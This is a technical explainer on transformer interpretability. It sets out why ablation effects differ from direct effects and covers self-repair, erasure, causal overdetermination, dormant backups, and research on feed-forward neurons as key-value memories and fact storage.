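# What a transformer component contributes and whether the model can do without it

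## Three questions about a component: what it adds, what its removal costs, what could replace it

Large language models produce text one piece at a time, and most of them share a neural-network architecture called the transformer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of such a network do. One of their standard tools is ablation, which means switching off one part of a trained model and measuring how much worse the model performs. The drop in performance can be a poor guide to what the part contributes, because the parts of a transformer all add to one shared total and later parts respond to what earlier parts have added. Removing a part that does a great deal can therefore make little difference, and the model can be unable to do without a part that adds almost nothing to the output. This problem is most pressing for feed-forward layers, which hold the larger share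 of a transformer's weights.

### From text to prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It starts by looking up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers: an attention layer and, after it, a feed-forward layer. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one, so that at any one token's position, in a lightly simplified form of the equation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ makes the change

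$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the attention layer's output and $m_\ell$ the feed-forward layer's. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and it is also the channel through which the layers communicate, so a later layer gets at an earlier layer's result by picking it out of the sum. Whatever a layer adds stays there until some later layer cancels it.

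This structure gives a natural way to divide the network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" for anything that adds its own output to the residual stream: an attention layer, one of its heads, a feed-forward layer, or a single neuron in a feed-forward layer.

Attention layers move information between tokens. The heads in a layer work in parallel. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of their linearly transformed vectors, and adds the result to the residual stream at the given position. In the prompt "The capital of France is", information about France can reach the vector at "is" only through attention.

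Feed-forward layers cannot move anything between positions. They transform each token's vector separately, with the same weights everywhere in the text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, gave the layer this form:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector from $d$ numbers to a larger inner width, the maximum turns every negative number into zero, and $W_2$ maps the result back to $d$ numbers. The offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, and several recent model families leave them out. Without the maximum or some other nonlinear function in its place, the two matrices could be multiplied into one.

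Each of the inner numbers is the activation of one neuron. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the product out neuron by neuron, which shows that the layer's output is itself a sum:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_u n_u(x)\, w_u$$

Here $n_u(x)$ is the activation of neuron $u$, and $w_u$ is that neuron's row of $W_2$, a fixed vector that the activation scales. A single neuron therefore counts as a component, and an experimenter can remove one neuron or all of them.

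Vaswani's team used $d = 512$ and a feed-forward inner width of 2,048, and a ratio of about four to one is still typical, according to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). Two matrices of that shape hold $8d^2$ weights (2.1 million at $d = 512$), and the attention layer beside them holds $4d^2$ (1.05 million). Feed-forward layers therefore account for about two-thirds of the total, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues point out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). This count leaves out the embeddings. Feed-forward layers are also less well understood than attention layers. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis and reported much less success with them than with attention heads.

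After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at each position. In RMSNorm, a common variant, it divides the vector by a scale $\sigma$, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

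The final vector is a sum and multiplication by a matrix is linear, so the logit of any token is also a sum, with one term from each component and one from the embedding. The only obstacle is the scale $\sigma$, which depends on the whole vector. Researchers handle this by fixing $\sigma$ at its value in the intact run.

### Direct effect and ablation effect

One component's term in that sum is its direct effect. For a component $c$ and the predicted token $t$,

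$$D_c = \frac{1}{\sigma}\; c(x)\, G\, u_t$$

where $c(x)$ is the component's output at the last position on input $x$, $G$ is the diagonal matrix of learned factors from the final normalization, and $u_t$ is the unembedding column of $t$. (Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so researchers usually subtract the average logit first. In that case $u_t$ is the token's column minus the average column.) McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tie this quantity to causal inference. It equals the amount by which the score would fall if the component's output became zero while every other component kept the output it had. A component at an earlier position in the text has no direct effect at all on the next token, because its output has to pass through an attention head to get there.

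Ablation replaces a component's output with some $\tilde c$ and recomputes the rest of the model, so the other components can respond to the change. The replacement is a vector of zeros in zero ablation, the component's average output over a set of inputs in mean ablation, and the component's output on a different input in resample ablation. The choice can change the result a good deal, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model.

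Writing $s_t(x)$ for the logit of the predicted token, the ablation effect is the intact score minus the ablated score:

$$A_c = s_t(x) - s_t(x \mid c := \tilde c)$$

A positive value means that removing the component lowered the logit, and so hurt the prediction. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda subtract in the other order, so their figures need a change of sign to fit this definition. Studies that measure loss instead of a logit also subtract the intact value from the ablated one, but their positive values do indicate harm, because loss rises as predictions get worse.

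Under zero ablation a short identity links the two quantities. Removing the component takes away its own term $D_c$. It may also alter the terms of later components and the final scale. Call the sum of all those other changes $R_c$, counted as positive when they raise the score. Then

$$A_c = D_c - R_c$$

In a made-up example from Rushing and Nanda, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is $R_c$, the part of the direct effect that the rest of the network made up for, which the literature calls self-repair or compensation. Rushing and Nanda use resample ablation, where the identity holds approximately because an output taken from an unrelated text usually has a direct effect near zero. $R_c$ can also be negative. If later components relied on the ablated one's output, their terms get worse too, and the logit drops by more than the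 direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found an extreme case in the early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, where ablation had large effects although the layers had almost no direct effect.

### Contribution, tolerance, replaceability

With these two measures it is possible to keep apart three questions that often get a single answer.

**What does the component contribute?** This question is about the intact model. The direct effect, which is what the component adds straight to the score, is the easiest part of the answer to compute. The component's internal role is wider and includes what it computes and how later components and the output use the result. For example, a feed-forward layer that converts a name into facts that a later attention head fetches would have a substantial role but perhaps no direct effect.

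**What happens when the component is removed?** The ablation effect measures how removing the component changes one prediction. Averaging this effect over many inputs gives the component's ablation tolerance, which is how little performance changes without it. Tolerance depends on the task and the performance measure. For example, if the correct token's logit is five higher than the next highest, lowering it by one doesn't change accuracy but does reduce the token's probability.

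**Can other components take its place?** This question has two versions, which different experiments test. A component is replaceable without retraining if other components of the same trained model supply the missing function at once. Ablation tests only this version. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, state explicitly that the ablated model must differ from the original only in the value of the ablated component. A component is replaceable with retraining if a model that trains without it learns to supply the function elsewhere. If ablating a component damages the model, that is only weak evidence that it can't be replaced with retraining, because the other components learned their weights while it was present and training did not require them to perform its function.

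A model that tolerates a component's removal can't necessarily replace that component without retraining. Other components may have supplied the missing function, but a model can also tolerate the removal without replacing anything, either because the task never used the component or because a later component had been cancelling most of its output.

Crossing contribution, as measured by direct effect, with tolerance gives four combinations:

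| | Removal tolerated | Removal not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Large direct effect** | The component raises the predicted token's score, yet the model performs about as well without it. | The component raises the predicted token's score, and the rest of the model does not make up the loss. |
| **Small direct effect** | The component adds little to the score, and the model performs about as well without it. | The component adds little to the score, but the model performs badly without it. |

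The top right and bottom left cells are what we would expect if a component's contribution were the same quantity as the loss from removing it. In the other two cells, inferring one from the other gives the wrong answer. The bottom left cell also contains both idle components and dormant backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a dormant backup as a component that has little effect while some primary set of components is present and a large effect after that set is removed. Ablating components one at a time cannot distinguish backups from idle components.

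### Three inferences that do not follow

*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) follows the usual reasoning about ablation. It uses ablation to test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and counts a neuron as causally important if removing it significantly harms performance. This is unobjectionable as a definition of importance, but problems arise in the conclusions people draw from it.

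The model tolerates the removal of any component in the top left cell, but that doesn't mean the component is unused. McGrath and colleagues warn against reading a weak ablation result this way. Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a component would be if it had a high direct effect but the rest of the model perfectly repaired its loss. It could be considered irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Much of the puzzle comes from wanting one number. Such a component has a large $D_c$ and an $A_c$ of zero, which are equally valid measurements of different runs of the model.

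Inferring that removing a component must hurt because the model uses it is the same error in reverse. Later components compute their outputs from the residual stream, so when ablation changes the stream, they can add more of what is missing. McGrath and colleagues expected a layer's ablation effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation destroys the direct effect and may also break later layers that relied on that layer. They mostly found the opposite. Their expectation assumes that $R_c$ is zero or negative, which nothing in the architecture guarantees.

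Components with quite different roles can produce equally large ablation effects, so a large effect doesn't show what a component does. The component may have supplied the answer, or retrieved a fact that a later layer turns into the answer. It may only have added a roughly constant vector that later weights depend on, so that zero ablation does damage even though the component carried no information about the input. The replacement value can also cause some of the harm because, as Li and Janson point out, it may make the model treat the input as a different one.

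Knowing what a component writes is not enough to establish its role either. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) selected neurons and other directions in four language models because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, then measured how each affected the model's verdict on true and false statements. One or two per model accounted for about half of the effect. Of the rest, some did nothing in the intact model and others pushed the model away from the correct verdict, regardless of what the words they promoted or suppressed suggested.

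## Causal theory: why one ablation cannot identify a role

Very different arrangements of components can produce the same ablation effect. For example, in each of four made-up circuits, zeroing the output of a component A lowers the predicted token's score by exactly 0.6.

### Four circuits with the same ablation effect

In the plain circuit, A adds 0.6 to the score and no other component responds when A is gone. In the backup circuit, A adds 2.0, and a later component B adds nothing when A is present but 1.4 when A is gone. In the eraser circuit, A also adds 2.0, but a later component E subtracts 1.4 when A is present and nothing when A is gone. In the relay circuit, A adds nothing to the score directly but writes a feature into the residual stream that a later component C needs in order to add 0.6.

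The table gives further measurements. A positive effect means the score falls, and "the later component" is B, E or C.

| Circuit | Effect of removing A | Direct effect of A | Effect of removing only the later component | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.6 | (none responds) | (none responds) |
| Backup | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Eraser | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Relay | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

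A researcher can compute A's direct effect from the intact run. The effect is 0.6 in the plain circuit and 0 in the relay circuit, which is enough to identify those two. It is 2.0 in both the backup and eraser circuits, so it cannot distinguish them. In each of these, removing A subtracts 2.0 and the later component's change adds back 1.4.

Removing the later component distinguishes the eraser from the backup. Removing the eraser while A is in place raises the score by 1.4. Removing only the backup leaves the score unchanged because the backup was adding nothing, but removing it together with A lowers the score by the full 2.0.

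The researcher can do this second ablation only if they know which later component to remove. One way to find it is to compute every later component's direct effect before and after ablating A. B's direct effect goes from 0 to 1.4, and E's goes from −1.4 to 0.

### Erasure and self-repair as functions

McGrath and colleagues reduce the backup and eraser patterns to a pair of toy functions. Let $u$ be the input, let $x$ be the output of the component under study, with $x = u$ in the intact model, and let $f$ be everything that later components add:

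$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

They ask which choices of $f$ would make the ablation effect zero, so that setting $x$ to 0 leaves $y$ unchanged. One is erasure:

$$f(x,u) = -x$$

The other is self-repair:

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under erasure, $y$ is always 0, with or without the component. Under self-repair, $y$ is always $u$, because later components supply $u$ when $x$ does not. Ablation leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but under erasure the component's contribution never reached the output. The backup and eraser circuits are weaker versions of these functions. With $u = 2.0$ and $f$ multiplied by 0.7, each gives an ablation effect of 0.6.

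The erasing function depends on $x$ alone, so a later component could implement it by reading A's output and writing the opposite. The self-repair function also depends on $u$, so the later component needs its own route to the input to supply what is missing when A is ablated. The residual stream can provide that route because it bypasses A.

The self-repair function also models only complete removal. If an experimenter halved $x$ instead of removing it, the function would still add all of $u$, and $y$ would rise to $1.5u$. The paper that introduced both functions calls them stylised, but it also reports both patterns, in partial form, in a 7-billion-parameter language model.

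### Overdetermination and preemption

A simple counterfactual account of causation holds that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Courts use this as the "but-for" test, and ablation applies the same test to a component. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, repeats a well-known counterexample in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, although it plainly broke the bottle.

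This is a case of preemption, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes as two routes that might each have been sufficient for the outcome, where only one operates and the other is prevented from operating. In overdetermination, both routes operate. If the two rocks hit the bottle together and either would have been enough to break it, the breaking does not depend on either throw individually.

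Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has inherited this weakness and therefore systematically misses redundant causes. He imagines two neurons that feed a third, where either alone drives the third close to its maximum and both together drive it only slightly higher. If each sends a signal of 1 and the third neuron's output cannot exceed 1, removing either neuron changes nothing, but removing both turns the third neuron off. A search that ablates one component at a time would discard both.

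The two neurons need not have the same role. In another of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms and the other political terms, and both feed a neuron that predicts country names. The two could be interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but a more varied set would include questions that activate only one of them.

Preemption is easier to uncover, because a researcher who has found the primary component can remove it and see which others start to matter. Mueller holds that single ablations would find the primary component and miss only the backup. This is true of the backup circuit above, where removing A still lowers the output by 0.6. But if B supplied the full 2.0, removing A would leave the output unchanged, and single ablations would miss both components.

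Mueller argues that a model may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, a search that accepts missing some causes to stay manageable would miss particular kinds more often. He also considers the objection that a network's effects come in degrees, whereas a bottle either breaks or doesn't. Measuring degrees helps with partial causes, but two components with nearly identical effects can still mask each other's effects, and researchers often turn the measurements back into a yes or no by keeping only the components whose effects exceed some threshold.

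It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Mueller concedes that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model when he wrote, although researchers had documented cases of preemption. The effects of components that push in the same direction usually add up, so each component makes a measurable difference. For overdetermination to occur, something downstream has to level off as the combined effect grows.

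The final softmax levels off, so the size of an ablation's effect depends on whether we measure it in probability or logits. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and two components each add 5 to the correct token's logit lead. The model gives that token a probability of 0.99995 with both components, 0.993 with one and 0.5 with neither. Removing one component alone barely changes the probability, even though each removal lowers the logit lead by 5.

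To remedy this, Mueller proposes both searching over sets of components and supplementing ablation with the opposite intervention. A researcher would inject a high activation into an inactive component and count the component as a cause if this produces the behaviour. Either of the two redundant neurons would pass this test on an input where both are normally inactive.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how much the effect of removing a component can differ from the effect of restoring it. Their main case is GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The score is the lead of the correct name, "Mary", over "John". They paired each sentence with a corrupted one that had no repeated name, then swapped the outputs of single heads between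 the two runs. Replacing one head's output in the normal run with its output from the corrupted run lowered the lead by 0.29, while putting the same head's normal output into the corrupted run raised it by 2.58.

Restoring also missed some heads. Those that detect the repeated name had almost no effect when restored one at a time, because their contribution depends on other heads being active too, but removing them from the normal run did have an effect. A researcher who used only one of the two interventions would therefore have missed one group of heads or the other.

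Mueller's paper raises a second problem, which is relevant to erasers. The output can depend on B, and B on A, without the output depending on A. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can strongly affect later components that strongly affect the output, yet removing it may barely change the output, because the component also triggers whatever offsets its effect.

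### What Halpern's definition adds, and what it costs

If one layer acts in the intact model and others compensate when it is gone, which of them is responsible for the output? McGrath and colleagues raise this question and suggest looking to theories of actual causation, which concern the causes of a particular event instead of general regularities. In Halpern's version, $\vec X = \vec x$ is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. Both must have happened. Some set $\vec W$ of other variables must exist such that, with $\vec W$ held at the values it actually had, changing $\vec X$ prevents the outcome:

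$$O(\vec x', \vec w) = 0 \quad \text{for some } \vec x' \neq \vec x$$

Here $O$ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, $\vec x'$ is the changed value of $\vec X$, and $\vec w$ stands for the actual values of $\vec W$. All remaining variables respond as they normally would. The last condition is that no smaller part of $\vec X$ is enough.

Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because it would make no difference whichever facts we held fixed.

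For a transformer, the second condition covers both measurements from the previous section. If $\vec W$ is empty, the test is an ordinary ablation. If $\vec W$ contains every other component, the test measures the direct effect. The definition also allows $\vec W$ to contain any selection of the other components.

Applying it to the four circuits requires a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the predicted token leads its nearest rival by 1.0, the rival's score stays fixed, and A has only two possible values, its normal output and zero. In every circuit, removing A alone reduces the lead to 0.4, so the model still predicts the same token. In the backup circuit, removing A while holding B at 0 reduces the lead by 2.0 and the model predicts the rival, so A is a cause of the original prediction. In the plain and relay circuits, removing A never reduces the lead by more than 0.6, so A alone is not a cause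 there.

A is a cause in the eraser circuit too, because removing A while holding E at −1.4 again causes a drop of 2.0. This result is harder to accept, since E subtracts 1.4 only because A is present. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. By the definition, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival, although there would have been no poison without it. Halpern avoids this conclusion by excluding scenarios that are less normal than what actually happened, such as the assassin poisoning coffee that contains no antidote. It is hard to say what would count as normal in a network, where holding a component fixed usually creates a state that no input would produce.

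Halpern's definition also gives only limited help with overdetermination. If lightning and a dropped match would each have burned down a forest, neither is a cause by itself under the definition. The two together are the cause, and each is part of it, so a researcher would still need to find the pair.

The answer can also depend on which variables the model includes. A model of the rock-throwing with variables only for the two throws and the bottle has the same form as the forest fire model, so it can't single out Suzy. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) gives an example in which a general and a major both order a private to charge. In a model where either order is enough, both count as causes. Adding a variable for whether the major's order takes effect, which the general's order prevents, makes the general's order the only cause. The private behaves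 identically in the two models for every combination of orders, so watching him can't settle which model is right. Researchers know exactly how a network's parts are connected, but they still have to choose whether to treat layers, heads or neurons as the variables.

The definition is also hard to check. For one head in GPT-2 small, the other 143 heads alone provide $2^{143}$, or about $10^{43}$, possible sets to hold fixed. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For a cause with several variables, one must also show that no smaller set would suffice. Checking this definition still takes less computation than checking earlier versions, which is one reason *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts it.

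### Dormant backups, idle components and interactions

In the backup circuit, studying the intact model might at least have shown that B responds to the same inputs as A. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that even this kind of information can be useless. The proof constructs a model with a primary set of components, a backup $b$ and an idle component $n$. Both $b$ and $n$ have an activation of 1. The logits are

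$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\right] w$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation, $w$ is a fixed change to the logits, and $q$ is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal. The idle component appears nowhere in the formula.

With the primary set in place, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does. Ablating either $b$ or $n$ has no effect, and the derivative of the logits with respect to either activation is zero. Any importance score that depends only on a component's activation, its derivative and its single-ablation effect is therefore the same for $b$ and $n$. When the primary set is removed, the bracket equals $a_b$. The logits don't change, because $a_b = 1$, but removing $b$ now takes away all of $w$, while removing $n$ has no effect.

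Injecting activations into the intact model would not help either, since $a_b$ has no influence while $q = 1$. But the result shows only that such a case is possible, and only for those three measurements of individual components. Someone who could read the formula, or the weights that implement it, would see that the model uses $b$ and not $n$. A backup that is not perfectly dormant would also leave some trace in the intact model.

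The same paper breaks down the effect of removing several components at once. Let $\delta_M$ be the ablation effect of a whole set $M$. For two components, the interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the separate ones:

$$I_{12} = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2$$

If component 1 is A and component 2 is the later component, the circuits give

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{backup:}\quad & 2.0 - 0.6 - 0 = 1.4\\
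\text{eraser:}\quad & 0.6 - 0.6 - (-1.4) = 1.4\\
\text{relay:}\quad & 0.6 - 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.6
\end{aligned}$$

The interaction is also the amount by which one component's ablation effect changes when the other is also ablated. The backup's effect rises from 0 to 1.4, the eraser's effect rises from −1.4 to 0, and the effect of the relay's later component falls from 0.6 to 0. Because only one later component responds in each circuit, the interaction equals the compensation $R_A$ from the previous section. The interaction is the same for the backup and the eraser, so telling them apart also requires the single-ablation effects.

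*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids this problem by comparing the sizes of effects. It computes the average squared size of a component's effect on the logits after removing the primary set, weighted using the model's output probabilities, and subtracts the same quantity computed before removal. If we use the plain square of the effect on one score instead, the result is $1.4^2 - 0 = 1.96$ for the backup and $0 - 1.4^2 = -1.96$ for the eraser.

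For larger sets, the joint effect is the sum of one term for every non-empty subset:

$$\delta_M = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq M} I_T$$

Three components give seven terms (three single effects, three pairs and one triple), and each additional component roughly doubles the number. If the question is only how one component relates to a known primary set, four runs are enough: the intact model, the model with the component removed, the model with the primary set removed, and the model with both removed. These runs show how much the component's effect changes when the primary set is removed, which equals the sum of all the interactions that link the component to the set. Interactions of opposite sign can cancel in this sum.

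Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the same decomposition for resample ablation, which they call activation patching, and find both positive and negative interactions in GPT-2 small. Removing the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output raised another head's ablation effect from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected if that head is a backup. Interactions were negative between the heads that detect the repeated name and the later heads that use this information, as in the relay circuit.

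One head fits none of the four circuits. It lowered the correct name's lead when the copying heads were present (an effect of −0.36) and raised it when they were absent (0.24).

### When there is nothing to replace

Removing a component can also leave the model's predictions unchanged when there is no backup or eraser. The rest of the model may not use the component's output, as with the idle component in the proof. The component may write in a direction that no later weights pick up, or it may raise every logit by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. No joint ablation would reveal a backup for such a component, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the output is unused, because there are too many combinations to test.

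Alternatively, the test may not require what the component does. Halpern gives a variant of the coffee story in which the assassin decides not to use the poison, but the bodyguard adds the antidote anyway. Removing the antidote makes no difference to the drinker, but this doesn't show whether the antidote works, which only poisoned coffee would test.

The choice of replacement input can have the same effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used corrupted sentences with no repeated name, a head that helps detect repetition had the second-largest ablation effect of the 144 heads. They also tried sentences with the two names swapped. These still contained a repeated name, so the replacement output supplied much of what the head normally contributes, and the head dropped out of the top 26.

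## Reading outputs and weights: what feed-forward layers appear to do

Ablation tests how a model behaves without a component. To learn what the component does in the intact model, researchers can look at which inputs activate it, what its weights write into the residual stream, and which internal states carry a particular piece of information. Research of this kind produced its main ideas about feed-forward layers between 2020 and 2022. Later work has kept the broad picture that neurons respond to patterns in the text and promote groups of tokens, but has weakened the claims about where a model stores facts and how much a single neuron explains.

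### Neurons as keys and values

Geva and colleagues describe a feed-forward layer as a memory with one key and one value per neuron. The key $k_u$ of neuron $u$ is its column of $W_1$, and the value is $w_u$, the row of $W_2$ that its activation scales. Leaving out the offsets, the activation depends on the dot product of the incoming vector with the key, which is large when the two point in similar directions:

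$$n_u(x) = \max(0,\; x \cdot k_u)$$

This reading of the layer's equation would be just as true if the weights were random. The empirical claim is that keys match recognisable patterns in text and values promote tokens that fit those patterns.

To check the keys, they took ten random neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model and ran the model on every sentence of its Wikipedia training text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students in natural language processing looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". Patterns of meaning, such as text about television shows, were more common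 from layer 10 up.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because only one student judged each neuron and the study had no random set of sentence beginnings for comparison. The 25 strongest matches also don't represent what a neuron usually does. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, so the average neuron fires on at least a tenth of inputs, far more than one narrow pattern could explain.

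To read the values, they multiplied each one by the unembedding matrix, as the model does with its final vector, and noted the top-scoring token. They then compared this token with the word that came next in the text that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. Random guessing would give 0.0004%, so the link between key and value is real, but for the great majority of neurons the top-scoring token was not the exact word that came next.

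Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, therefore looked at the top 30 tokens for each value instead of only the first. If we ignore the final normalization, adding neuron $u$'s output to the residual stream multiplies the probability of token $t$, relative to other tokens, by

$$\exp\big(n_u(x)\; w_u \cdot u_t\big)$$

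where $u_t$ is again the token's unembedding column. The dot product is fixed by the weights and ranks the whole vocabulary, while the activation sets how strongly the ranking applies on a given input. Annotators looked for a concept that at least four of the 30 tokens had in common, such as drinks or past-tense verbs. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to such a concept, against 22.7% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. People evidently find patterns in noise too, but they find more than twice as many in real values.

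A whole layer's output was much harder to read than a single neuron's. Excluding common function words and punctuation, only 19.7% of its top tokens fitted a concept in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2. Similarly, the earlier study had found that in at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. A layer's output therefore combines the effects of many neurons and can't be read directly from a list of what each one promotes.

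The 2022 study also tested whether layers raise the winning token's score or lower the scores of its competitors. It examined the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer. When a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, the neuron that raised that token's score most added 8.5 on average, and the neuron that lowered it most subtracted 4.9. When a layer moved a token out of first place, the ten neurons' mean effect on that token's score was close to zero (0.1), so the token lost its place mostly because other tokens' scores rose.

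As a further test, Geva and colleagues chose ten GPT-2 neurons whose values promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and held their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Forcing the neurons on therefore had the effect that their values' top tokens suggest. The test does not show whether the model normally relies on these neurons to avoid toxic text.

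The key-value description is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from it and, as its title indicates, reports that neurons are almost as easy to interpret as the features from a popular alternative. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to re-express a model's activations as features people can name.

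### From patterns to facts

If neurons store associations between patterns and words, some of them might store facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks in a text. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, let $P(n)$ be the probability of the correct answer when a neuron's activation is $n$, and let $\bar n$ be its normal activation. They scored the neuron by raising its activation gradually from 0 to $\bar n$ and adding up the gradient along the way:

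$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar n \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar n)\, d\alpha = P(\bar n) - P(0)$$

By basic calculus, the second equality holds, so the score equals the effect of zero-ablating the neuron, measured in probability. The integral was approximated in 20 steps. A neuron with a perfect backup would therefore score zero, however much it contributed in the intact model.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept neurons that scored highly on most of several differently worded prompts for the same fact, and called these knowledge neurons. It found about four per fact on average, but this doesn't measure how many neurons a fact needs, because the paper adjusted the cutoff until the average fell between two and five. The specificity of the neurons is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts about different relations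 shared 0.09.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation lowered the probability by only 1.5%. Some drop was to be expected for the knowledge neurons, since they were selected using the effects of ablating single neurons. But about 70% of the original probability remained, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these few neurons store the fact. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the approach to a model that handles images as well as text. Its results also depended on the selection method. Suppressing neurons chosen by an earlier method left other knowledge most intact but had less effect on the target knowledge, apparently because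 those neurons weren't closely tied to any particular knowledge.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, approached the question through the flow of information. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers record every internal vector. In the second they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer, "Seattle". The third run repeats the second but puts back one recorded vector at one token and layer. The effect of that vector is the gain in the probability of the correct answer $o$:

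$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{noise, one vector restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o)$$

Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Restoring the layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject (all or part of "Needle") recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

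In a further test, they restored a vector while holding the feed-forward outputs at their noisy values. Restoring a vector at an early layer no longer helped, but restoring one at a later layer still did. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

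If this is right, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one layer. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as a store of associations between activation patterns and outputs. This differs from the account with one key per neuron, because here the key $k_*$ is the pattern of activations across the whole layer at the subject's last token. ROME first finds an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and then changes the matrix $W$ (the transpose of $W_2$) to

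$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying by $k_*$ confirms that $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The matrix $C$ records which activation patterns are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other associations as little as possible. In a test on 10,000 facts, edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary retraining of a single layer. It is evidently easy to make a layer produce a new answer, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the layer stored the old one.

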